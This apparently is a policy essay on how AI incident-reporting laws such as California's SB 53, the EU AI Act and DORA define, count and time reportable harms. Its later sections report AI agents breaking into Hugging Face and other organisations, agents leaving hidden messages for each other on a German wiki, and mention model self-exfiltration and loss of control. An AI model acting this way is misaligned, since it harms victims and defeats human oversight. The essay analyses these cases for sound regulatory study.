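SB 1047 might have covered the error if the system had been large enough. Its list of harms ended with "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity, which could include a deadly blackout. It also covered acts by an AI system with little human supervision, if the same acts by a human would be a crime requiring gross negligence. A sufficiently reckless forecast might have met that test. SB 53 has neither provision.

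The legislature's account of the danger doesn't readily explain the gap. SB 53's findings mention catastrophic risks from both "malicious uses and malfunctions". The Assembly committee described unreliable output and loss of control as kinds of malfunction, and warned that a flaw in one widely used model could cause failures across whole sectors. Of the problems the committee described, only loss of control is clearly on the list.

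### How narrow should the definition be?

Narrow definitions give companies more certainty. Before release, a developer can test a model for weapons knowledge, hacking ability and attempts to escape control, but it cannot test every way an ordinary mistake might combine with hot weather and a neglected power line. If any material contribution to a large harm counted, the developer of a popular model might have to examine thousands of accidents in which somebody had used it. Most of the reports would probably be about hospitals, factories and power stations, which already have their own regulators.

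Narrow definitions also keep attention on the worst outcomes. A new office with a small staff could miss one escaped agent among hundreds of reports about wrong answers. SB 53's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, described the reportable events as "carefully defined", and the narrowing helped answer opponents of the bill. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 suggests that a broader law might not have passed.

The list of conduct settles easy cases such as the bad forecast, but developers still have to interpret "material", "expert-level" and "meaningful human oversight". For example, it is unclear whether a hacker who glances at an agent's work once an hour is exercising meaningful oversight.

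The definition's main drawback is that it misses contributors. SB 53 places its duties on companies that train frontier models, not on the firm that turns a model into a forecasting tool or the grid operator that relies on it. Developers of smaller models have no duty to report either, though SB 53 encourages reports about those models. In his veto message on SB 1047, Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might become as dangerous as the largest ones, or more so, and that a law about large models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 has the same weakness, and the legislature conceded in the bill's findings that models behind the frontier may one day need further legislation.

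The definition of a critical safety incident may also exclude moderate harms, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out unsupervised on its user's orders, killing 30 people, or a chemical attack that kills 20 with a model's expert help. Either could be an early sign of something much worse. A mass-harm threshold makes sense for deciding which risks belong in a developer's framework, because the framework is meant to prevent catastrophes. It makes much less sense for incident reports, which should reveal a dangerous pattern before it kills more than 50 people. A legislator could keep the threshold for planning and require a report whenever conduct on the list contributes to any death or serious injury.

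From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The required review does not include the definitions of "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident". Changes resulting from it could therefore bring more companies under the law without adding the forecasting error to the events they must plan for or report.

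## Where one incident ends and another begins

SB 53 and the laws copied from it count deaths within "a single incident", but contain no rule for telling one incident from several. Suppose the supplier in the grid example sells forecasts to 30 small grid operators. In spring it sends them all the same faulty update, which makes the forecasts too low on hot days. Three week-long heatwaves follow, starting six weeks apart. A different ten operators have a blackout in each heatwave, and two people die in each blackout. Under a law with SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths, but without its list of conduct, the 60 deaths are a catastrophe if they belong to one incident and not if each blackout is a separate incident.

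An aggregation rule determines when several events are assessed together as one incident. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) list the lack of an agreed rule among the field's unsolved problems. They ask when an incident begins and ends, whether repeats of the same failure count once or many times, and how to count a harm spread over many deployments of one model. The answers matter less when the threshold for harm is low. One death is enough under the EU's AI Act, so a rule would mainly affect whether a regulator received 30 reports or one.

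### Three wordings

The wording of SB 53 doesn't settle whether the blackouts are one incident or several. "Single incident" sounds like something that happens in one place at one time, which would make each blackout separate. But the law refers to harm "arising from" the incident, so a lawyer for the families could argue that releasing the update was the incident and that all 60 deaths arose from it.

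The OECD's phrase "series of events" clearly allows an official to group the blackouts as one incident, but it doesn't specify what makes events a series. EU law on computer failures in finance is slightly more specific. It defines an incident as "a single event or a series of linked events" (text reproduced by Springlex, 2025), but "linked" could mean linked by time, place or cause.

Treaties on liability for oil spills and nuclear accidents use a third wording, a "series of occurrences having the same origin". This does give officials a test, but to apply it they have to find the origin of every event, so a definition that seemed to depend only on effects also depends on causes.

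Suppose five of the 30 operators had also neglected their lines so badly that they would have had the same blackouts even with correct forecasts. Under the but-for test, the update caused only the other 25 blackouts, which killed 50 people, one too few for a catastrophe. Under the NESS test, the update was a cause of all 30, which killed 60 people. Whether a catastrophe happened therefore depends on which causal test applies, and the drafter did not specify one.

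"Same origin" also doesn't specify which origin to use. The ten blackouts in the first heatwave share two origins, the weather and the update. Grouping the blackouts by weather gives three incidents with 20 deaths each, while grouping them by update gives one incident with 60. An emergency planner has good reason to prefer the first count, and an AI regulator has good reason to prefer the second.

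A drafter could avoid causes by grouping events by time and place, for example by counting all blackouts in one region within a week as one incident. Officials could apply that rule on the day. But it would split the update's victims among three heatwaves and include any unrelated blackout from the same week.

### How insurers count

Insurers have argued for decades about where one incident ends and another begins, because many policies limit what they pay "per occurrence". The best-known dispute followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Silverstein Properties had just leased the World Trade Center and insured it with about two dozen companies for roughly $3.5 billion per occurrence. Two hijacked planes hit the towers sixteen minutes apart. If the attacks counted as two occurrences rather than one, the insurers would owe up to $7 billion instead of up to $3.5 billion.

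Only one of the insurers had issued a final policy by then, so the courts had to work out which draft wording bound each of the others. A form circulated by Silverstein's broker grouped all losses "attributable directly or indirectly to one cause or to one series of similar causes". In *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company* (2003), reproduced by OpenJurist, a federal appeals court held that two crashes under a single coordinated plan were at least a series of similar causes, so the three insurers bound by that form faced one occurrence. The form used by another insurer, Travelers, did not define "occurrence". Silverstein argued that only the direct physical cause of a loss counted under New York law, which would make the crashes two occurrences. The court found that the term had no settled meaning in New York law and left a jury to decide how many occurrences there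 were under that form.

Nobody disputed what had happened that morning, but juries then treated the attack as one occurrence for some insurers and two for others. The first trial ended with one occurrence for insurers bound by the broker's form, according to Insurance Journal's *Jury Rules WTC Attacks Were Two Events* (2004). In the second, jurors deliberated for 11 days and found two occurrences for nine other insurers, which raised the most those nine could owe to $2.264 billion, as National Underwriter's *Insurers Win One, Lose One In WTC Trials* (2004) reported. An appeals court upheld both verdicts, and Claims Journal (2006) put Silverstein's total entitlement at about $4.6 billion.

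An older case from New York is closer to the grid example. In *Arthur A. Johnson Corp. v Indemnity Insurance Co.* (1959), two walls built by the same contractors collapsed 50 minutes apart in very heavy rain and flooded two adjacent buildings. The insurer argued that the rain made it one accident. The court counted two because it traced the damage to a separate negligent act in building each wall. The appeals court in the towers case explained in its judgment (on OpenJurist) why that reasoning need not apply there. Liability insurance covers the policyholder's own negligence, so a court has no reason to look for causes further back than the negligence. Property insurance covers outside dangers such as fires and deliberate attacks, so a court may have to look further back.

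How far back to look therefore depends on what the count is for. A law about AI developers' conduct could trace the harm back to the developer's own act, which in the example is one update, so there is one incident. If the law were about grid operators who failed to check their forecasts, there would be 30 separate failures to count.

Courts do not always group events this way. Insurance Law Alert's *Second Circuit Rules That Series of Related Events Constitutes Three Separate Accidents* (2015) describes a chain of road accidents that began when a truck's dump box hit an overpass and came off. The court counted three accidents. A judge who took the same approach to the update might well count 30.

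The parties also have a financial interest in how incidents are counted. A policyholder wants more occurrences when each has its own payment limit, but fewer when each has its own deductible. A company that must report only incidents with more than 50 deaths will nearly always prefer to count the harm as many small incidents rather than one large one. This is a good reason to write down the counting rule before an incident happens.

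### The EU's rule for computer failures in finance

The EU has written one down for banks, insurers and other financial firms. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires them to report "major" computer incidents. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024). A failure is generally major if it affects critical services and crosses at least two of a list of thresholds, such as more than 10% of the service's clients affected or more than two hours of downtime in a critical service. Under Article 8(2), several smaller failures count together as one major incident if they meet three conditions:

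- They happened at least twice within six months.
- They have the same apparent root cause.
- Together they meet the criteria for a major incident.

All but the smallest firms must check for such patterns every month. The Commission's reason is that repeated failures with a similar cause can reveal serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk, even if each failure is minor.

Suppose a database fault takes down a bank's payment service for 90 minutes in March and affects 6% of its clients. In May the same fault takes the service down for another 90 minutes and affects a different 6%. Neither failure crosses the thresholds for downtime or clients, but together they come to three hours and 12%, so the bank must report a major incident. If the same clients were affected both times, it is unclear from Article 8 whether the total is 6% or 12%.

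The word "apparent" means the bank can group the failures on the evidence it has, without first proving what caused them. The rule still depends on causes, but the bank needs much less proof than a court would require.

The main weakness of DORA's rule on recurring incidents, when applied to AI, is that each firm looks only at its own failures. If a fault at one cloud provider hits 40 banks once each, no bank has a recurring incident. Likewise, each of the 30 grid operators has had only one blackout and two deaths. A rule like DORA's would catch the update only if the supplier, or a regulator that received reports from all the operators, had to count the incidents.

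### A test on ten incidents

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, propose an aggregation rule for AI as part of a larger framework. It is meant to help officials and companies decide when an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

1. Was AI a causal factor, and how confident is the assessor?
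2. Is the system in scope? The paper proposes no excluded fields.
3. Does the event call for immediate escalation? This covers expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, uncontained theft of a dangerous model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over its system.
4. Is the incident part of a broader pattern?
5. Has harm occurred in a recognised category, and has it reached level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") on a severity scale from MIT?
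6. Does the spread of the incident across borders require international coordination?
7. Does irreversible harm have consequences in other countries?
8. Was there a near miss that other AI systems could repeat?

The result is "escalate", "alert" or "discard". These eight come from a list of 27 candidates. The framework leaves out intent because it is rarely known early, and cites the International Health Regulations as a precedent. It does take into account whether AI was a cause.

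Under the fourth criterion, incidents form a cluster if they share a root cause and fall within a time window, and the assessor adds up the harm across the cluster. The window is about 30 days for a technical cause, such as the same model or dataset; about 60 days for a contextual cause, such as the same way of deploying different systems; and about 90 days for a "capability" cause, where different models independently develop the same behaviour, such as flattering their users. Gomez and colleagues cite DORA as a precedent, but they describe its shared root cause and six-month window as alternatives, when the regulation requires both.

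Applied to the 30 blackouts, the rules give very different results:

| How the blackouts are grouped | Incidents | Deaths in the largest | More than 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 30 | 2 | No |
| By heatwave | 3 | 20 | No |
| By faulty update, with no time limit | 1 | 60 | Yes |
| By faulty update, within 30 days | 3 | 20 | No |
| DORA's rule, applied by each operator | 30 | 2 | No |
| DORA's rule, applied by the supplier | 1 | 60 | Yes |

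The 30-day window fails here because more than a month passes between the last blackout of one heatwave and the first of the next. Gomez and colleagues chose a short window for technical causes because shared infrastructure tends to fail everywhere at once. But a fault that appears only in hot weather, or only at the end of the tax year, can lie dormant for more than 30 days.

The framework was tested on ten documented incidents, and some of the facts were then changed to see when the result would differ.

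| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's coding agent for espionage against critical infrastructure | Escalate |
| Users of xAI's Grok created sexualised images of people without their consent, at about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left its database exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
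| An AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Police in India stopped an alleged ricin plot in which AI involvement was unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities to violent chats by a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI | Escalate |
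| A network linked to Russian military intelligence seeded the web with disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate |

The framework worked best on incidents with a clear beginning and a traceable role for AI, such as the espionage campaign. It worked less well on the Grok images and the chatbot harms, where many small events add up. Gomez and colleagues found that, for a single interaction, they essentially could not answer the but-for question behind the first criterion, which is whether the harm would have occurred without the AI. A person in a mental health crisis may have lost a job, stopped taking medication and talked to a chatbot every night for months. No one can observe how those months would have gone without the chatbot, let alone without one particular conversation. Gomez and colleagues suggest also looking for a pattern of interaction that produces harm at a different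 rate from some baseline.

This is convincing for psychological harm but less so for the images. Someone who finds a fake picture made with Grok can usually say that it would not exist without an image generator, even if the user might have used a different one. The main problem with the images is instead that there is no rule for adding them up. Each one might score 2 or 3 for severity, and thousands of users made them without coordinating.

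The paper is inconsistent about how the framework handled that. In one passage, the total harm from the images reaches the severe level and meets the fifth criterion. In another, the images never rise above level 3 in any category, and the incident escalates only because it spread across borders. The first account suggests that adding up harms works, while the second suggests that the severity scale missed them.

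The test is also limited in other ways. Ten incidents is a small sample, and the authors chose them to cover a range of risks rather than at random. They tested their own framework, without outside assessors or agreed correct answers to compare with their results. They acknowledge that the sample is small and that other assessors might make different judgment calls, and they recommend exercises with a wider group. The military case ended in "discard" because of an exclusion for military systems, although the framework is supposed to have no exclusions. The last two incidents in the table also overlap. The disinformation network has a single number in the AI Incident Database, but the paper counts it once on its own and again as part of the influence campaigns, so it is hard to say whether there were ten incidents.

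The test is still good evidence that such rules can fail on real cases, because one clear failure is enough to show that. It is much weaker evidence that the framework would work well if other people used it.

### Harm without a single origin, or without an end

A rule that grouped events by time would count the Flash Crash of 2010 as one incident, since a chart of share prices shows roughly where it started. A rule that required the same origin would work much less well. Gomez and colleagues note that the causes were still in dispute fifteen years later, because the collapse arose from the interaction between trading systems rather than from any one of them. If each sale was a reaction to earlier sales by other systems, investigators can trace the whole chain without finding a common origin. The wording "series of linked events" suits this case better, since the trades were linked to one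 another even if they had no common origin.

Psychological harm among users of one chatbot, by contrast, has an obvious common factor but no clear start or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment", such as a distorted sense of reality. It found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations and mild potential in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Neither company's figures count people harmed by a chatbot. Many of the 500,000 would presumably have had the same symptoms without ChatGPT.

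Gomez and colleagues call this kind of harm a "standing condition". Any chatbot used worldwide will always meet the criterion for spread across borders, so it would be permanently escalated, and officials would soon stop paying attention. If they ignored the condition instead, they would not notice it getting worse. The paper's solution comes from finance, where regulators accept that some fraud happens daily and act when losses exceed a set tolerance. The AI industry would first have to agree on categories of harm, since OpenAI and Anthropic measure different things. Companies would then have to monitor those harms continuously instead of publishing occasional studies, as they do now. Finally, somebody would set the tolerances, and a company would report a sudden spike or a sustained rise above the usual level.

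Tracking the rate of a harm over time would give it something like a start and an end. If the rate doubled the week after a new model came out and fell back when the company withdrew it, a regulator could treat those weeks as one incident without knowing which users the model had affected. The rise would be a reason to suspect the model, but not proof, because something else that happened that week might have caused it.

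However, a tolerance for changes would miss a chatbot that harmed people at a high but steady rate from its first day, because the usual level would already include the harm. If the number of users doubled while the rate stayed at 0.07%, twice as many people would be affected, but a monitor that tracked only the rate would miss the increase. A regulator would therefore need limits on the rate itself and the total number of people affected, as well as on changes in the rate. Setting the limit on the rate would require comparing users with similar people who do not use chatbots, which is hard because people in distress may be more likely to use them. For now, as Gomez and colleagues point out, each developer in effect sets its own tolerance.

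### One permanent incident?

A wide aggregation rule, which counts all harms connected with one system together, would eventually turn every widely used system into one permanent incident. Suppose that a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users contributes to five deaths a month around the world. After eleven months the total is 55, which counts as a catastrophe even though nothing unusual happened in any month. A less popular chatbot that was ten times as dangerous per user might stay below the catastrophe threshold for years.

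A time window does not solve this, because with so many users, another related death will nearly always occur within 30 days. If each death extends the cluster, the cluster never closes. Gomez and colleagues' framework is open to this objection because "same model" is enough to count as a shared technical cause. Its capability category is even wider, so false statements by chatbots from five different companies could all belong to one incident.

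The objection is much weaker if events are grouped by defect instead of by product. When a car's brakes fail 30 times because of the same faulty part, people treat the failures as one problem, without adding in every other crash involving that model. In the grid example, the defect is the faulty update. The incident starts when the supplier releases it and ends when the last operator has removed it. If the supplier leaves it in place for three years and people keep dying, the incident should stay open for three years. Wide aggregation can also reduce paperwork, since the supplier can file one report instead of 30 operators each filing their own.

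Grouping by defect works less well when nobody knows what the defect is, as with the chatbots. A tolerance probably works better there, despite its gaps. Where the defect is known, a simple rule would count events together if one correction would have prevented them all. This is a but-for test, so it would leave out the five operators with neglected lines and put the toll back at 50. A drafter could instead count every blackout in which the faulty update was in use. The toll would then be 60, including ten people who would have died even with correct forecasts.

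## Reporting before the cause is known

An official can group the 30 blackouts under one faulty update only if somebody reports them. The reports would be most useful in the week after the first heatwave, when 20 people have died and nobody has connected their deaths with the update. The second heatwave is about five weeks away. If the regulator notices the pattern and the supplier withdraws the update before then, that will save up to 40 lives. A full inquiry into the causes would probably not finish until after the third heatwave.

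Many reporting duties start only when a company finds or suspects a causal link. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) object that governments require incident reports to find out what happened, so it makes little sense to require a company to know what happened before it has to report. They are writing about US state laws on frontier AI, but the point applies to any reporting trigger that refers to causes.

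Reporting rules can require a much weaker causal link than rules for awarding damages, because a mistaken report wastes little more than the time it takes to write, unless somebody later uses it in a lawsuit.

### From "in use" to "caused"

Existing rules differ widely in how strong a link they require. If each one applied to the forecasting supplier in the grid example, the supplier would have to report at very different times:

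| Link that starts the duty | Where it applies | When the supplier would have to report |
|---|---|---|
| The system was in use | US order on automated vehicles | When it hears about the blackout |
| The harm was associated with operation | Aviation | When it hears that people died because the power was off |
| The system may have contributed | US medical devices | When somebody notices that the forecast was too low |
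| A causal link is reasonably likely | Article 73 of the EU's AI Act | When engineers have worked out roughly how the shortage arose |
| The system caused the harm | Loss of control under California's SB 53 | When an inquiry has settled the cause, perhaps a year later |

Of these reporting rules, the Standing General Order of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires the weakest link between the system and the harm. Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers and operators to report certain crashes if an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that both steers and controls speed, was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Because the trigger is involvement, nobody has to decide whether the software, another driver or a patch of ice was to blame, and a company still has to report if the software handed control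 back to the driver two seconds before the impact. Under the amended version of June 2025, companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag. Minor crashes of self-driving vehicles go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000.

Aviation reporting requires slightly more knowledge of the cause. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, defines an accident as an occurrence "associated with the operation of an aircraft" in which someone dies or suffers a serious injury, or the aircraft suffers major damage or goes missing. The injury has to result from being in the aircraft, touching part of it or standing in its jet blast. Injuries from natural causes don't count, and neither do those that people inflict on themselves or each other. Turbulence that breaks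 a passenger's leg is therefore an accident, but a heart attack during the flight is not. The cabin crew can usually make this judgement about causes on the spot, without knowing why the aircraft was flying through turbulence.

US rules require a medical device manufacturer to report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it has information that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The FDA counts user error as one way this can happen, whereas the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 excludes incidents due to unexpected user errors. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. A similar rule would cover the bad forecast on a mild day. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*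 (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) repeats a finding by Gomez and colleagues that SB 53 has no duty to report near misses.

Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". A supplier that thought there was a one in ten chance its forecast had contributed could say that the link was possible but not reasonably likely. But if someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link, which is close to the American rule for devices.

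SB 53 requires the strongest causal link of the five, but only for one kind of event. A developer that loses control of a model must report it if the loss of control is "causing" death or injury. Taken literally, the developer has no duty to report while the cause is still in doubt, which may be when the authorities most need to know about the loss of control.

### Lists of events

The drafters of the International Health Regulations found another way to get early reports. They listed four diseases that a government must always notify to the World Health Organization, even if there is only one case: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. A second list includes cholera, pneumonic plague and Ebola. For these, and for any other event that might be of international concern, officials answer four questions:

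1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread across borders?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

The government must notify if the answer to any two questions is yes. The rule expressly covers events with unknown causes or sources. The lists still include some causes, since a diagnosis of smallpox identifies a virus.

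LawAI, a research institute, wants a similar list for AI in California, where an executive order calls for officials to recommend changes to the law. Under its proposal, developers would have to report certain events whether or not anyone had been harmed. These include the theft of an unreleased model's weights, a model getting around its developer's controls, and an autonomous cyberattack. LawAI prefers such events because people can observe them. SB 53 now requires developers to judge whether a deception shows increased catastrophic risk, and LawAI doubts that any developer can do this with confidence.

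Some items on LawAI's list are harder to observe than a case of smallpox. If a model connects to a website it was not supposed to reach, it may have bypassed a control, or an engineer may have forgotten to set one. A developer could spend a week arguing about which happened. The list would work better if it included the connection itself, whatever its cause.

China already requires providers of generative AI to remove unlawful content, adjust their models where necessary and report the matter to the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies. This duty applies whether or not anyone has traced a harm to the content.

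### When the clock starts

Deadlines are easy to compare, but they run from different moments:

| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Standing General Order, serious crash | 5 days | The company has notice of the crash |
| US medical devices | 30 days, or 5 working days for urgent dangers | The manufacturer becomes aware of a reportable event |
| Article 73, general limit | 15 days | The provider or deployer becomes aware of the serious incident |
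| Article 73, death | 10 days | The same |
| Article 73, widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The same |
| EU Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | The provider becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| SB 53 | 15 days | The developer discovers the critical safety incident |
| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers that the incident poses this risk |
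| International Health Regulations | 24 hours | Officials finish their assessment |

NHTSA defines "notice" to include information from any source, even a newspaper article or a lawsuit, so a company cannot delay a report by postponing its investigation.

Article 73 is less clear about when the clock starts. Its outer limits of 2, 10 and 15 days make more sense if they run from when the supplier learns of the harm. A supplier might argue that they run only from when it learns that its forecast contributed, because a "serious incident" is by definition one to which the AI system led, directly or indirectly. But the supplier must report immediately anyway once a link is established or reasonably likely, so on that reading the outer limits would be almost pointless. If they run from when it learns of the harm, a supplier that reads about the deaths on a Monday has until Thursday of the following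 week to find out whether a link was likely. If it still doesn't know by then, Article 73 allows it to send an incomplete report and finish it later.

This would also help investigators. Article 73 requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes. Otherwise, a forecasting firm that retrains its software every night could overwrite the faulty version before anyone asked to see it.

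Under the Code of Practice, a model's provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for an infringement of fundamental rights. As act legal explains, the provider's first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the evidence of the model's involvement, as far as the provider knows them, and notes what is missing. The provider then sends updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The root cause analysis can wait until the final report, which is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

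The Code's approach suits a harm with several causes much better than a single deadline would. In the grid example, the provider of the model behind the bad forecast could report after ten days that the model was involved, and that the heat and a failed line might also have contributed. Its later reports could add the missed inspection. The approach's weakness is that the reporting period starts only when the provider learns that its model was involved, which may never happen.

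California's SB 53 requires much less. According to LawAI, a developer has to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description. The developer therefore has to judge whether the incident qualifies at the start, when it knows least. It may amend its report when it learns more, but does not have to.

### The Cruise crash

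On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The human driver fled. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The first collision, the second collision and the dragging all contributed to the pedestrian's injuries. If Cruise had only had to report crashes that its software caused, it could have argued that the driver who hit her first caused this one. But the Standing General Order required a report whatever the cause, because the automated system was driving and a pedestrian was badly hurt. Under the version then in force, Cruise had to send a first report within a day and an update within ten days.

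Cruise filed both reports, but neither mentioned that its car had dragged her. A reader would have learned only of a hit-and-run by a human driver in which a Cruise car was the second vehicle. NHTSA could have learned more about the software from the dragging, which the human driver did not do, than from any other part of the crash. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid a further $500,000.

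The involvement trigger therefore worked, but the regulator still didn't get the fact it needed. A weak trigger makes a company report an event but leaves it free to choose which causes to describe. This is a serious gap for harms with several causes, because a company can write an accurate report that mentions only the causes others are responsible for. Regulators could narrow the gap by asking for recordings and logs from a fixed period before and after the event, instead of relying on the company's description.

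### OpenAI's reports to the EU

In July 2026, Hugging Face had to report a break-in without knowing who was responsible. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July, blamed an autonomous AI agent and informed law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the models were its own. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 records of the agent's actions but didn't know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The victim of an attack can often describe its effects at once, but the developer may be the only one who can identify the cause, so a regulator needs reports from both.

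OpenAI also informed the EU. Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three other organisations, had both briefed them before the incidents became public, according to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and formally requested more.

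It is less clear whether OpenAI reported a second incident. Between 11 May and 2 July, its agents used a German wiki for software developers to leave results and messages for each other. Outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, then confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* treated this as a report about the wiki, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* states that OpenAI did not report the wiki incident. Regnier did not name the incident in the remarks ABC Color quotes, so he may have meant the earlier report about Hugging Face. He also declined to say when the report arrived, so nobody outside the Commission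 and OpenAI can tell whether it came "without undue delay", as Article 55 requires.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act required any of this, partly because it is unclear whether the harm qualifies. Bastians and Herbosch think that only "serious harm to property" could plausibly cover the Hugging Face breach, and the Act seems to mean physical property. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models extend the duty to serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure. That clearly covers the theft of a model, but Hugging Face's servers were neither OpenAI's model nor its infrastructure. Bastians and Herbosch reply that the Commission's examples include "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of a secure environment, so a model can be the attacker as well as the target. That argument is weak because it relies so heavily on the prefix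 "self-". The Code of Practice is a better basis, because OpenAI signed it and its list of reportable harms includes serious cybersecurity breaches, but it does not bind a court.

The other difficulty is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reported that nobody is sure how this applies when a model leaves a contained test and affects real systems. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that some experts think the Act does not apply to the break-ins, while a Commission official thinks it can if an escape affects the EU market. Bastians and Herbosch argue more narrowly that the incident became reportable because it involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July during the incident, and the Act accepts an indirect link. They argue that the report then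 also had to cover the unreleased model that did most of the damage.

This argument probably succeeds for Hugging Face, but it makes the duty depend on a coincidence. If unreleased models had carried out the same attack alone, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report. An involvement trigger that covered only models on the market would have the same gap, however weak a link it required between the model and the harm.

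It is less clear that any of the Code's deadlines applied to the wiki case, since The Next Web points out that nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. Euractiv also reports that OpenAI filed nothing about RubyGems, a software package registry that its agents targeted in May. Researchers say the agents tried to exploit a security flaw there, but OpenAI says it could not confirm this. If OpenAI reported only the breach with an obvious victim, it read the duty narrowly, but that reading is quite easy to defend from the text of the Act.

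Outside researchers uncovered both the wiki and the RubyGems incidents. A reporting duty that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident is of little use if the company isn't looking for incidents, and may even reward it for not looking. LawAI therefore wants its list of reportable events to come with a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting them. Signatories of the EU Code already agree to monitor press reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents to them. In November 2025, however, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI announced one in September 2026.

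The US state laws would probably not have led to a report on the Hugging Face incident either, because only their category for deception could plausibly apply. The public evidence did not show whether the models had deceived OpenAI or had only used every means available to finish the task. The incident also had to demonstrate a material increase in catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to meet. OpenAI would have had to investigate its own models in some depth to find out whether it was required to send California a short description of what they had done. As late as the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report after such incidents.

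### Missed reports and irrelevant ones

The usual argument against weaker triggers is that regulators will receive more reports than they can handle. BSA (2025), a trade association for software companies, urged the Commission to limit reporting to genuinely serious harms. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that the draft guidance on Article 73 is meant to prevent "reporting fatigue" by limiting overlaps between EU reporting duties.

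The Standing General Order is a good test of this worry because very little is needed to trigger a report. When NHTSA first published the data in 2022, covering a little over ten months, companies had reported 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance and 130 of vehicles with automated driving systems. Nobody was injured in 108 of the 130, and in many of them another vehicle had run into the automated one from behind. Most of those reports probably revealed little about the software, but the total of 522 was small enough for a small team to read every report. For comparison, Schwab and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database, which takes cases from any field and any country, recorded 362 incidents in 2025.

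The FDA's trigger requires a stronger link than NHTSA's, but the FDA still receives more than two million reports about medical devices a year, mostly because so many events could qualify. Hospitals use many devices on people who are already ill, and many of those people get worse or die. Under an involvement trigger, the number of reports equals the number of harms above the threshold multiplied by the share in which the system was in use. Suppose a country has 20 deadly blackouts a year and every grid operator uses AI forecasts. The regulator gets 20 reports. If the country also has 200,000 hospital deaths a year, half of them in hospitals where doctors use AI to transcribe their notes, the same trigger produces 100,000 reports, nearly all of them useless.

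So an involvement trigger suits power grids, driverless cars and other settings where serious harm is rare and the AI does a job that affects safety. It doesn't suit chatbots or office software, where a reporting rule would probably need to require at least that the AI "may have contributed" to the harm. Even that could produce a great many reports about products with hundreds of millions of users.

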